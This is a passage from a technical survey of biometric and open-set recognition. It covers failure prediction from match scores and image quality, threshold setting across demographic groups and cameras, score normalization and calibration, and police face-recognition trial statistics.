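For an input from a known class, this value approaches $-1/p$ as the training set grows, where $p$ is the number of dimensions. For an isolated input, all the distances are similar and the value is close to zero. When distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are compared with a fifth distance of 5, the value is −0.81. When 11, 12, 13 and 14 are compared with 15, it is −0.19. The method also avoids a weakness they found in the Extreme Value Machine, which tends to assign an unknown object to a known class that lies far from all the others.

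### OpenMax since 2024

Radio engineers still use OpenMax to recognise transmitters. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies it to drone signals. Its only adjustable setting is the number of distances in the fit, which the researchers chose on validation data to balance accuracy on known and unknown drones. *C$^2$T-OpenMax* (2026), which identifies WiFi devices, addresses a flaw in the fit. A few unusual training signals can shift a class average, changing the distances and which of them count as the largest. The method therefore leaves out training signals that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence.

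In image recognition, according to *COSTARR* (2025), neither OpenMax nor the Extreme Value Machine did much better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. Newer methods use the length of the network's feature vector, the internal representation from which it computes the logits, because unknown inputs tend to have shorter vectors. PostMax combines that length with extreme value theory, while *GHOST* (2025) replaces the Weibull tails with a Gaussian model for each class. With a large vision transformer and a difficult set of unknown classes, GHOST reached an AUROC of 0.81 for separating known from unknown images, compared with 0.75 for softmax confidence. On an easier set, a nearest-neighbour method reached 0.86 and GHOST 0.84.

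van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, compared OpenMax with softmax confidence, the largest logit, PostMax and GHOST. On small images the choice made little difference, although the largest logit gained up to 2.2 points over softmax confidence on a measure that combines correct classification with the rejection of unknowns. On larger ImageNet tasks, the three methods that use feature length, directly or through the largest logit, consistently did better than OpenMax and softmax confidence with most forms of training. The exception was training that deliberately shortens the features of example unknowns. When those examples resembled the known classes, it shortened the features of the known classes too, and the methods that rely on length could then make matters worse.

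All five methods work on the output of a network that has already been trained. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that such methods cannot help where known and unknown classes overlap in the network's features. The equivalent for a matcher is a match score that falls within the range of the non-match scores.

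## Predicting match errors from score patterns and image quality

The Weibull test needs no record of past errors. An operator who has such a record can use it to train a predictor that learns which score patterns accompany errors. Other predictors use image quality instead of scores, so they can flag a likely failure before the matcher makes any comparisons.

### Training a predictor on past searches

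Boult, Scheirer and Rocha (2011) describe how to train a failure predictor in a patent application, *System And Appartus For Failure Prediction And Fusion In Classification And Recognition*. An engineer searches the gallery with probes whose identity is known, and records the sorted scores from each search and whether the top candidate was the right person. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that separates the successes from the failures. The rule takes the scores from a new search and predicts success or failure.

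Boult and colleagues report that several earlier studies found that learning failed on raw scores but worked on the differences between them. The invented searches below show what the differences can reveal.

| Search | Five highest scores | Gaps from the top score | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61, 0.52, 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 | 0.09, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.61, 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.42 |

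Searches A and B have the same top score and the same gap to the runner-up. In search B the top candidate scores only slightly above the others, while in search A it scores far above most of them. A rule that adds up the gaps and predicts success when the total exceeds 0.50 would accept A and reject B.

Li, Gao and Boult introduced this kind of predictor in 2005, using AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak rules into one vote. Scheirer, Bendale and Boult (2008) report in *Predicting Biometric Facial Recognition Failure with Similarity Surfaces and Support Vector Machines* that, at its best settings, the predictor missed 2% of the failures while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct results, or missed 1% while flagging 50%. Also in 2005, Riopka and Boult trained a neural network on a wavelet summary of the scores and reported that more than 90% of its predictions were right. That figure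 is hard to interpret without the matcher's error rate. If a matcher finds the right person in 85% of searches, always predicting success is right 85% of the time.

Scheirer, Bendale and Boult used a support vector machine. It computes

$$u = w \cdot x + b$$

from the feature vector $x$, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that successes fall on the positive side and failures on the negative side, with as wide a margin between them as possible. Moving the cut-off for $u$ away from zero trades missed failures against false alarms.

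They tried four sets of features. The simplest was the gap between the first and second scores. The second was the gaps between a high score and each score below it, as in the example. The third was a cosine transform of the top scores, which summarizes the shape of their curve. The fourth used the positions of the eyes, which face matchers of the time needed to line up two photographs. The researchers shifted the assumed eye positions in steps of 3 pixels, producing 225 versions of each view, and recorded how the score changed across versions. This set needs no gallery of other people, so it also suits one-to-one verification.

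All the photographs came from FERET, and a search counted as a success if the right person ranked first.

| Matcher | Right person ranked first | Training samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBGM, three variants | 82% to 85% | 2,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Robust PCA | 97.2% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Robust Revocable PCA | 87.4% | 600 | 200 |
| Commercial matcher | 60% | 1,000 | 400 |

Among the features that use the whole gallery, the nine gaps from the top score to scores 2 to 10 did best overall. The gap between the first two scores gave a usable predictor in only two of the experiments. Lists of gaps that started from the second or third score also did poorly, so the predictor needs both the top score and enough other scores to compare it with. With the eye-shift features, the predictors for Robust Revocable PCA and the commercial matcher missed about 10% of failures at a false alarm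 rate of about 5%. If 160 of 400 searches failed, a predictor with those rates would accept 228 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted searches would fall from 40% to 6.6%.

These results are less reliable than they appear. Scheirer and colleagues plotted only the features that worked, leaving out cases in which the support vector machine failed to separate successes from failures. Some test sets also contain very few failures. If Robust PCA failed as often on its 1,000 test samples as it did overall, about 28 of them were failures, and missing one more would raise the miss rate by over three percentage points. On the commercial matcher, two feature sets produced no false alarms, which the researchers took as a sign that they needed more data.

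### What training gains, and what it gives up

*Learning for Meta-Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2012) compared trained predictors with the Weibull test on biometrics, object recognition and image retrieval. The trained predictors were more accurate in every assessment. Combining several feature sets, or the decisions of several predictors, improved accuracy further. The trained predictors also beat the cohort method, which judges a score by comparing it with the scores of similar people.

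The learned rule may have an advantage partly because the scores in a list are not independent. Boult and colleagues argue that training searches can capture the dependence between scores and let the rule compensate for it, whereas the Weibull fit treats the scores as independent draws. They acknowledge that learning takes a great deal of labelled data, and suggest producing more by making shifted copies of existing samples.

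A trained rule also depends on the matcher whose scores it was trained on. Suppose a new camera multiplies every score in the invented example by 0.7. The Weibull test's decision stays the same, but the gaps in search A now add up to 0.483 instead of 0.69, so the rule with a cut-off of 0.50 predicts failure. Subtracting a constant from every score would leave the gaps unchanged. Dividing the gaps by the spread of the list would protect the rule against rescaling, but not against a change in the list's shape.

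Such changes in shape are likely. Scheirer, Bendale and Boult explain that a list with a clear peak in one system can be flat in another with a larger population or scores that vary more from person to person. Relatives and repeated photographs of one person also change the shape. The researchers therefore describe training as specific to "a particular system installation". Their experiments did not test a move to another installation, because they drew the training and test samples at random from the same collection.

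Dutta, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers (2015), in *Predicting Face Recognition Performance Using Image Quality*, object to all score-based features because a low non-match score can mean either that the two faces are different or that the images are poor, and the score alone does not show which. In his thesis, *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015), Dutta examined a measure of how distinctive a person's face is, computed from that person's non-match scores, and found it unstable when image quality changed. This is good evidence against applying that measure to blurred images when it was computed from sharp ones, but weaker evidence against the gap features, because the scores they compare come from the same probe and so share some of the effects of blur.

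### Measuring the quality of a sample

In biometrics, a sample's quality is its usefulness for recognition, which can differ from how good it looks. The best-known early measure is NIST's Fingerprint Image Quality, or NFIQ, from 2004. It uses features such as the clarity of the ridges, the number and quality of the minutiae (the points where ridges end or split) and the size of the print. A neural network turns these into a prediction of how far the print's match score will lie above its non-match scores:

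$$z = \frac{s_{\text{match}} - \text{mean of non-match scores}}{\text{standard deviation of non-match scores}}$$

If the match score is 0.61 and the non-match scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08, $z$ is about 5.1. NFIQ then sorts prints into five levels, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Training requires pairs of prints from the same finger to compute $z$, but the trained network needs only one print, so a scanner can prompt the person to try again while they are still there.

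Dutta and colleagues predict error rates instead of a quality level. They list the measured qualities of both photographs, such as pose and lighting, in a vector $q$, and the matcher's false match and false non-match rates at its threshold in a vector $r$. From training data they estimate how often each combination of $q$ and $r$ occurs, using a mixture of Gaussian distributions. For a new pair of photographs, the prediction is the average of $r$ given the observed qualities:

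$$\mathbb{E}(r \mid q) = \int r\, f(r \mid q)\, dr, \qquad f(r \mid q) = \frac{f(q, r)}{f(q)}$$

No collection contains thousands of comparisons for every combination of pose and lighting, so the researchers divide the range of qualities into small overlapping regions and model the uncertainty of the error rates in each one. Two errors in 40 comparisons and 200 errors in 4,000 both give a rate of 5%, but the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points in the first case and 0.34 in the second. They then train the mixture on samples drawn from these regional models, so that regions with few comparisons produce a wide range of possible rates.

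Dutta and colleagues tested the method on six face matchers, two of them commercial, and three collections of photographs. It predicted error rates well when the tool that measured image quality was accurate and unbiased. According to Dutta, the largest source of wrong predictions was variation in qualities that the tool did not measure. This limits how well any such predictor can work with a new camera, which may change one of those unmeasured qualities. Even for frontal photographs with good lighting and neutral expressions, one vendor's error curve for its matcher differed markedly from the curves that Dutta and colleagues measured on the three collections.

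Image quality includes how well the face is aligned. To isolate the effect of misalignment on accuracy, Dutta shifted hand-marked eye positions on frontal photographs taken in constant light. For matchers that are sensitive to misalignment, he recommends including features that predict the eye detector's accuracy. A dark or turned face can harm recognition both by causing eye-detection errors and by obscuring the features that the matcher compares.

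The current international standard for face image quality is ISO/IEC 29794-5, published in 2025. Its reference software, OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), comes from a project led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. OFIQ gives a photograph an overall score and separate scores for properties such as sharpness, head pose and lighting. A photographer can use the separate scores to see what to correct. The overall score comes from a face recognition network, so an agency that uses a different matcher should check how well the score predicts that matcher's errors.

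### Reading an error-versus-discard curve

In a 2007 study of how to evaluate quality measures, Grother and Tabassi promoted the error-versus-reject curve, now usually called the error-versus-discard curve, which makes this check possible. It plots the error rate that remains after the operator discards the lowest-quality comparisons, while the matcher's threshold stays fixed. The quality of a comparison is usually the lower of its two images' quality scores.

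The curve is closely related to the risk-coverage curve, but it uses the share discarded instead of the share accepted. In this invented example, a matcher makes 50 false non-matches in 1,000 comparisons between images of the same person.

| Share discarded | Errors among those newly discarded | Errors left | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 20 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 3.2% |
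| 10% | 10 of 50 | 20 of 900 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 8 of 100 | 12 of 800 | 1.5% |

If the quality measure were unrelated to errors, the error rate would stay at about 5% however much the operator discarded. A perfect measure would bring the error rate to zero at a discard rate of 5%, by removing only the 50 errors. Dutta includes this ideal curve as a benchmark.

The steepness of the curve matters as much as its height. The first 50 discards remove 20 errors, but the last 100 remove only eight, along with 92 correct comparisons. A passport counter would have to take 92 more photographs to replace them, while a criminal investigation, where nobody can take the photograph again, may lose 92 leads. The curve also covers only one kind of error. Removing blurred images can reduce false non-matches without reducing false matches, so false matches need a separate curve.

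A quality measure may be unable to reach the ideal line, because one image often takes part in several comparisons, some right and some wrong, and discarding it removes them all. Dutta and colleagues mention greedy pruned ordering, a method that estimates the best result any quality measure could achieve for a given matcher and data set. A measure that falls well short of the ideal line may still be close to this more realistic limit.

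Scheirer, Bendale and Boult object to both this curve and the common practice of drawing a separate accuracy curve for each level of image quality. They argue that separate curves exaggerate the value of quality and do not show whether a particular image will fail. On 12,000 outdoor images taken in varied weather, they plotted missed failures against false alarms for three quality measures and a combination of them, and judged none of the four suitable for predicting failure. Two predictors that used the score list did better on the same images. They had an advantage in this comparison, because the score list includes information from the search itself and a quality measure does not.

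### Can a quality score predict errors at all?

In *Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer and colleagues cite two findings by Beveridge and colleagues that challenge quality measures for faces. Images rated as out of focus produced better match scores, and different quality measures did not agree in how they related to recognition performance. A measure that equates sharpness with quality would then discard some of the most useful images. It is therefore risky to assume which properties help a matcher, but the findings don't show whether a measure trained on the matcher's actual errors would do better.

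Phillips and Beveridge argued more generally that finding a perfect quality measure would amount to finding a perfect matcher. The reasoning is simplest for one-to-one comparisons. If a monitor flagged every wrong decision and no correct ones, reversing the flagged decisions would eliminate all the matcher's errors. Perfect failure prediction is therefore at least as hard as perfect face recognition. Dutta and colleagues make the same point about predictors that try to label each decision as right or wrong, and they predict error rates instead.

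But a quality score can be useful even if it isn't good enough to justify reversing decisions. Among the first 50 comparisons discarded in the invented example, 20 decisions were wrong and 30 were right. Reversing all 50 would correct 20 errors but create 30 new ones, whereas discarding them lowers the error rate from 5.0% to 3.2%. Discarding helps whenever the flagged group has a higher error rate than the rest, but reversal helps only when more than half of the flagged decisions are wrong. Scheirer and colleagues accept that very bad quality is generally an excellent predictor of failure.

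Some errors have little to do with image quality. Boult and colleagues describe a classification called Doddington's zoo, in which "goats" are people who are hard for a matcher to recognize, "lambs" are people others are easily mistaken for, and "wolves" are people who are easily mistaken for others. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a lamb can get a high quality score and still lead to a false match. In that case, the list of match scores can give some warning if several candidates have similar scores.

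### Attaching uncertainty to a face or a score

Modern face matchers use a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, its embedding, and usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. A blurred photograph gets an embedding as definite as a sharp one. Shi and Jain (2019) addressed this with probabilistic face embeddings, which replace each number with a normal distribution. The original embedding supplies the mean $\mu$, and an added part of the network learns a variance $\sigma^2$ for each dimension. The score for two photographs is then the log-likelihood that both show the same underlying face. Apart from a constant, it is

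$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l}\left[\frac{(\mu_{1l}-\mu_{2l})^2}{\sigma_{1l}^2+\sigma_{2l}^2} + \ln\left(\sigma_{1l}^2+\sigma_{2l}^2\right)\right]$$

The first term gives less weight to differences in uncertain dimensions. The second lowers the score as uncertainty increases, because otherwise two very blurred photographs would seem to match.

In a single dimension with a combined variance of 0.02, doubling the distance between the means from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the score from 0.96 to −2.04. With a combined variance of 0.2, the same change lowers it only from 0.70 to 0.40, so the blurred pair, which has the larger variance, gives little evidence for or against a match. The learned variances can also serve as a quality score for discarding images, but using them in the comparison also changes the matcher's decisions.

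Huber and colleagues (2022) calculated the uncertainty of the comparison score and used it to estimate confidence in the verification decision. That confidence depends on the distance between the score and the threshold, relative to the score's uncertainty. For example, if a score of 0.50 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance that the error-free score is below a threshold of 0.45 is about 0.6%. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the chance is about 31%.

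This is the chance that the decision would change if the measurement had no noise, which differs from the chance that the decision is wrong. For example, two good photographs of identical twins can give a high score with very little uncertainty, even though the match is false.

*On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates a chosen quantile of the similarity score from attributes of both photographs and the people in them, such as resolution, age group and hair colour. For pairs of different people, the 99% quantile is the threshold that would produce a false match rate of 1% among pairs with those attributes.

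The model learns by minimizing the pinball loss. With $y$ as the observed score, $f$ as the predicted quantile and $\tau$ as the chosen level (here not the matcher's threshold), the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y-f) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-f) & \text{if } y \ge f \\ (1-\tau)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y < f \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.99$, the loss is 0.099 for a prediction that is 0.1 too low and 0.001 for one that is 0.1 too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 99% of the scores fall below the prediction. Training can use every pair of photographs, so 10,000 photographs provide almost 50 million pairs. Many of these pairs share a photograph, so they are not independent. Therezien and colleagues prove that the estimates still improve as the number of photographs grows, and that under mild conditions they improve faster than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

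The proof assumes that the photographs are independent draws from one population, so it gives no guarantee for a new camera or a different group of people. The researchers check the model by counting how many scores fall below the predicted quantile, and an operator could easily repeat this check on new data if they had pairs with known identities collected under the new conditions. If only 97% of non-match scores fall below a predicted 99% quantile, thresholds set by the model would let through three times as many false matches as planned. Therezien and colleagues consider it a largely open problem to understand why and when face recognition fails, even with a detailed list of image and personal attributes.

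## Match thresholds when people, cameras or databases change

A quantile model like that of Therezien and colleagues could give each kind of photo pair its own threshold. Most systems in use have one threshold for everyone because they usually cannot adjust it to suit the person in the photograph, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains. An engineer sets that threshold to reach a target error rate on one collection of images, but the same threshold produces different error rates for other people, other cameras and larger galleries.

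### Why a score is not a probability

Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000. NIST warns against reading any score as the probability of a match, and adds that a threshold often stops being valid when the developer releases a new version.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example from NIST's work in which four algorithms compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The fourth column shows how often photographs of two different people would score at least as high as the Lennon pair.

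| Algorithm | Year | Score | Different-person pairs scoring as high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 011 | 2024 | 6803.72 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| Paravision 020 | 2025 | 0.4118 | fewer than 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| NEC E20A | 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |
| Cogent A20A | 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | failed match |

Paravision's score of 0.41 is very strong evidence that both photographs show Lennon. The older algorithm's 0.56 is much weaker evidence, even though it would look stronger to someone who read the scores as percentages.

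The fourth column is more useful than the raw score, but it doesn't give the probability that a match is wrong either. That probability also depends on how common same-person pairs are, as with the disease test in the first section. For example, a threshold might pass 90% of same-person pairs and one in 1,000 different-person pairs. If an investigator uses it to compare 10,000 pairs, only one of which shows the same person, it produces on average 0.9 true matches and about 10 false ones.

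### Larger galleries produce more false candidates

The table gives the average number of false candidates per search, which is the false match rate times the number of enrolled images. It also gives the share of searches that return at least one false candidate, assuming independent comparisons.

| False match rate | Gallery | Average false candidates | Searches with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
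| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 million | 40 | almost all |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 million | 400 | almost all |

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, according to Grother. Apple adds that the chance is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. That rate suits a phone with one enrolled owner, but police also search much larger galleries. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes FACESNXT, a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs for 221 agencies. To average only 0.01 false candidates per search of those 40 million images, a matcher would need a false match rate of one in 4 billion.

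A stricter threshold prevents only some false matches. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin, so a gallery of 40 million different people would include about 280,000 people with a twin. In searches of 12 million mugshots, he attributes the highest non-match scores to twins, siblings and people enrolled under two identities. When one person is enrolled under two identities, a correct match between them is counted as an error, so measured false match rates at very strict thresholds partly reflect record-keeping mistakes.

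The arithmetic also assumes that the search compares the probe with each enrolled image individually. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some search algorithms do more than run these comparisons and sort the results, so their error rates need to be tested separately.

The make-up of the gallery matters as well as its size. If $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the false match rate between a probe from group $i$ and enrolled people from group $j$, and the gallery holds $n_j$ people from group $j$, NIST approximates the false positive identification rate for group $i$ as

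$$\text{FPIR}_i(\tau) \approx \sum_j \text{FMR}_{ij}(\tau)\, n_j$$

as long as the expected numbers of false matches are small. Suppose two people from group A falsely match once in a million comparisons, two from group B once in 50,000, and one from each group once in 10 million.

| Gallery | False candidates per search, probe from A | Probe from B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 from A, 2,000 from B | 0.008 | 0.041 |
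| 2,000 from A, 8,000 from B | 0.003 | 0.160 |

Group B's rate is five times group A's in the first gallery and 57 times in the second, although the matcher, threshold and gallery size stay the same.

### Measured differences between groups

NIST's current search test uses border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people as the gallery and about 858,000 visa-style photographs as probes. It groups people by sex and by four regions of birth. In one result that NIST highlights, searches for unenrolled East Asian women returned someone about 200 times as often as searches for unenrolled East European women, and searches for unenrolled West African women did so about 19 times as often. In another highlighted result, the rate was no more than three times that of East European women, so a buyer can avoid much of the difference by choosing a different algorithm.

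NIST cautions that these ratios apply only to this gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches come from a person's own group, East Asian women have 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as East European women, so the ratio between them is roughly 60 per comparison. West African women have fewer chances than East European women, so their ratio rises from 19 to roughly 50. These estimates are rough because some people have more photographs in the gallery than others.

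One-to-one comparisons remove the effect of the gallery. Grother reports results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. Different men born in Poland were falsely matched in about one in 24,000 comparisons, and different men born in Ghana in about one in 1,550. An agency that tested this threshold only on Polish men would underestimate the rate for Ghanaian men by a factor of about 15.

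False matches occur mainly between anatomically similar faces, even in excellent images, so better photography does not remove these differences. NIST explains that an algorithm can produce generally higher non-match scores for one group than for others when its training images include too few people from that group. Consistent with this explanation, NIST's 2019 study found that false match rates were generally higher for people from East Asia and Africa, but that some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for Europeans.

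False non-matches depend much more on the camera and on how people use it. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people from an angle. Both problems lower the affected group's match scores, so moving a lamp or raising a camera can change that group's error rate even if the matcher stays the same.

### Cameras, poses and old photographs

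Image quality affects the error rates at a given threshold. Grother shows that a poor image can raise the score between two different people instead of lowering it. When an algorithm compared a face image of only 32 × 24 pixels with one of 142 × 142, two different people received a high score, and the false match rate at a given threshold rose. Turning the head to the side raised both error rates, and changing the threshold can't undo that because lowering one rate raises the other.

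Grother advises keeping such images away from the matcher. He describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, resolution and other conditions within which recognition works. Very poor images, long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries account for the errors that remain in the best current algorithms.

The age of the photographs mainly affects the scores of same-person pairs. In a model of about 125,000 such pairs, Therezien and colleagues found that a larger age difference lowered the predicted 5% quantile, the score below which only one pair in 20 falls. For different-person pairs, lower image quality raised the predicted 95% quantile. Recent algorithms tolerate ageing better than older ones. Grother enrolled his 2004 portrait among 12 million other people, and 2026 algorithms found it with high scores from a 2021 photograph and from a 2014 photograph with his head turned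 90 degrees. This test covers only one person, and Grother also shows photographs of himself that the algorithms missed.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an NEC system for London's Metropolitan Police. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025), the laboratory found more false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, along with slight differences between some demographic groups. At 0.6 and above, it found no statistically significant bias. South Wales Police uses 0.64. The finding supports a high threshold but doesn't prove that groups have equal false positive rates, because a strict threshold leaves so few false positives that even a large ratio between two groups can fail to reach significance.

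Deliberate impersonation also changes the scores. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) found that fake faces and fingerprints tend to score between ordinary non-matches and genuine matches.

### Normalizing scores with a cohort

Speaker recognition researchers dealt with shifting scores early, because every telephone and microphone changes how a voice sounds. They first corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores of a cohort, a fixed set of recordings of other people.

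Z-norm corrects for differences between enrolled people. At enrolment, the system compares the new person's recording with the cohort's and stores the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of the resulting non-match scores. T-norm, which also appeared in the tests of the Weibull monitor, corrects for differences between probes. When a probe arrives, the system compares it with the cohort and computes $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$. The normalized scores are

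$$s_Z = \frac{s - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}, \qquad s_T = \frac{s - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

and the operator applies one threshold to them. In this invented example the threshold is 4.

| Case | Method | Raw score | Cohort mean | Cohort standard deviation | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical enrolled voice | Z-norm | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 4.5 |
| Enrolled voice that resembles many others | Z-norm | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
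| Typical probe | T-norm | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 4.5 |
| Same probe, microphone adds 0.10 | T-norm | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 4.5 |

Z-norm rejects the second case because a score of 0.46 is less unusual for someone whose voice resembles many others. T-norm cancels the effect of the new microphone in the last row. Z-norm could not, because with statistics stored before the microphone came into use, it would still subtract 0.10 and give 5.75. Many systems therefore use both, either averaging their results or applying one after the other.

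How well the correction works depends on who is in the cohort. In Grother's chart, a man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana falsely match about once in a million comparisons, the lowest value shown, while two men born in Ghana do so once in 1,550. A cohort of Polish men would give a Ghanaian probe a low $\mu_p$, so a stranger from Ghana would get an unusually high corrected score and could pass the threshold. One remedy is to compute the mean and standard deviation from only the cohort members who score highest against the probe, but this requires a cohort that includes some people who resemble it.

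Normalized scores aren't probabilities. If normalized non-match scores followed a standard normal distribution, about three in 100,000 would exceed 4. Real scores may have a heavier tail, so the operator has to measure the false match rate again after normalizing.

### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio states how much more often a score occurs when two samples come from the same person than when they come from different people:

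$$\text{LR}(s) = \frac{f(s \mid \text{same})}{f(s \mid \text{different})}$$

The likelihood ratio separates the evidence in the score from the circumstances of the case. After the comparison, the odds that the samples share a source are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Take a voice matcher whose non-match scores are normal with mean 0.10, whose match scores are normal with mean 0.60, and whose standard deviation is 0.10 for both. Dividing one density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

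$$\ln \text{LR}(s) = 50\,(s - 0.35)$$

A score of 0.45 then has a likelihood ratio of $e^5$, or about 148. If one comparison in 100 involves the same person, the odds after the comparison are 148 to 99, a probability of 60%. If only one in 40 million does, the probability after the comparison is about one in 270,000.

Real scores rarely follow such simple curves, so engineers estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled comparisons. The usual method, logistic regression, fits the log-odds of a match at score $s$ as $a + bs$. These log-odds depend on the share of matches in the training data, so the engineer subtracts the log of the ratio of matches to non-matches to get the log-likelihood ratio. With 1,000 matches and 100,000 non-matches, the amount subtracted is $\ln(1{,}000/100{,}000)$, or about −4.6. The result is valid only for conditions like those of the labelled data.

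### The cost of keeping an old threshold

With likelihood ratios, an operator can set the threshold before seeing any test results. Let $\pi$ be the share of comparisons that involve the same person, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{fa}}$ the costs of a miss and a false alarm. After dividing by $\pi C_{\text{miss}}$, the expected cost is

$$C = P_{\text{miss}} + \beta P_{\text{fa}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{fa}}\,(1-\pi)}{C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}$$

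Rejecting everyone gives a cost of exactly 1. If the likelihood ratios are correct, accepting when $\ln \text{LR} \ge \ln \beta$ gives the lowest cost. With equal costs and $\pi = 0.01$, $\beta$ is 99 and the threshold on $\ln \text{LR}$ is 4.60, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.442 in the example.

NIST's speaker recognition evaluations report the cost at this preset threshold, called the actual cost, and the minimum cost, which the evaluators find by using the true labels to try every threshold. The difference between the two is how much a badly placed threshold adds to the cost. Suppose new telephones add 0.08 to every score in the example.

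| Condition | Raw threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old telephones, preset threshold | 0.442 | 5.7% | 0.031% | 0.088 |
| New telephones, preset threshold | 0.442 | 0.9% | 0.44% | 0.445 |
| New telephones, best threshold | 0.522 | 5.7% | 0.031% | 0.088 |

The actual cost rises fivefold while the minimum cost stays at 0.088. The matcher separates speakers as well as it did before, so AUROC does not change. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, is 0.62% on both kinds of telephone. An evaluation that reports only AUROC and the equal error rate would not show the rise in actual cost.

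### Recalibrating without labels

Moving the threshold to 0.522 is easy for someone who knows which comparisons involve the same speaker. An operator with new telephones usually has thousands of scores and no such labels. Brümmer and Garcia-Romero (2014), in *Generative Modelling for Unsupervised Score Calibration*, proposed estimating the two score distributions from their mixture. In a simple form with a shared variance, the model is

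$$p(s) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_1,\sigma^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_0,\sigma^2)$$

The fitting algorithm starts with guesses for the two means, the variance and the share of matches $\pi$. It computes the probability that each score belongs to the higher curve, uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate all four values, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The likelihood ratio follows from the fitted curves:

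$$\ln \text{LR}(s) = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(s - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

With enough scores from the new telephones, the fit would give means near 0.18 and 0.68 and so a threshold near 0.522, which would remove the extra cost. On data from NIST's 2010 and 2012 speaker evaluations, Brümmer and Garcia-Romero's method compared well with calibration on labelled data.

The method depends on the match and non-match scores forming two distinct curves. If non-match scores are higher among speakers of one language, the model can fit the match curve to that group instead of to the matches. It also needs enough matches to locate the match curve. A conference line where half the callers are who they claim to be provides enough, but a street camera that sees one listed person among several thousand passers-by provides very few. The threshold also often lies far out in the tail of the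 non-match scores, so a normal curve that fits most of those scores can still give the wrong false match rate.

Therezien and colleagues suggest using their attribute-based quantile model to shift each score so that its predicted quantile matches the expected one. The model needs labelled pairs for training but none from the new conditions, provided the attributes capture what has changed. Their attributes account for only part of the variation, reducing the quantile loss by 33% to 37% for same-person pairs and by 17% to 22% for different-person pairs. They do not report how much the adjustment would lower error rates.

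### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from marked vans between 22 June and 31 October 2026. The cameras compared passers-by with an alert list of people the police were looking for. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the force's figures for the first three months, and the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures. The last column is calculated from the force's figures.

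| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The force presents 0.00065% as a sign of high accuracy. This is the risk that someone who walks past the van will trigger a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 3.1%, or about one in 32. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should publish both figures.

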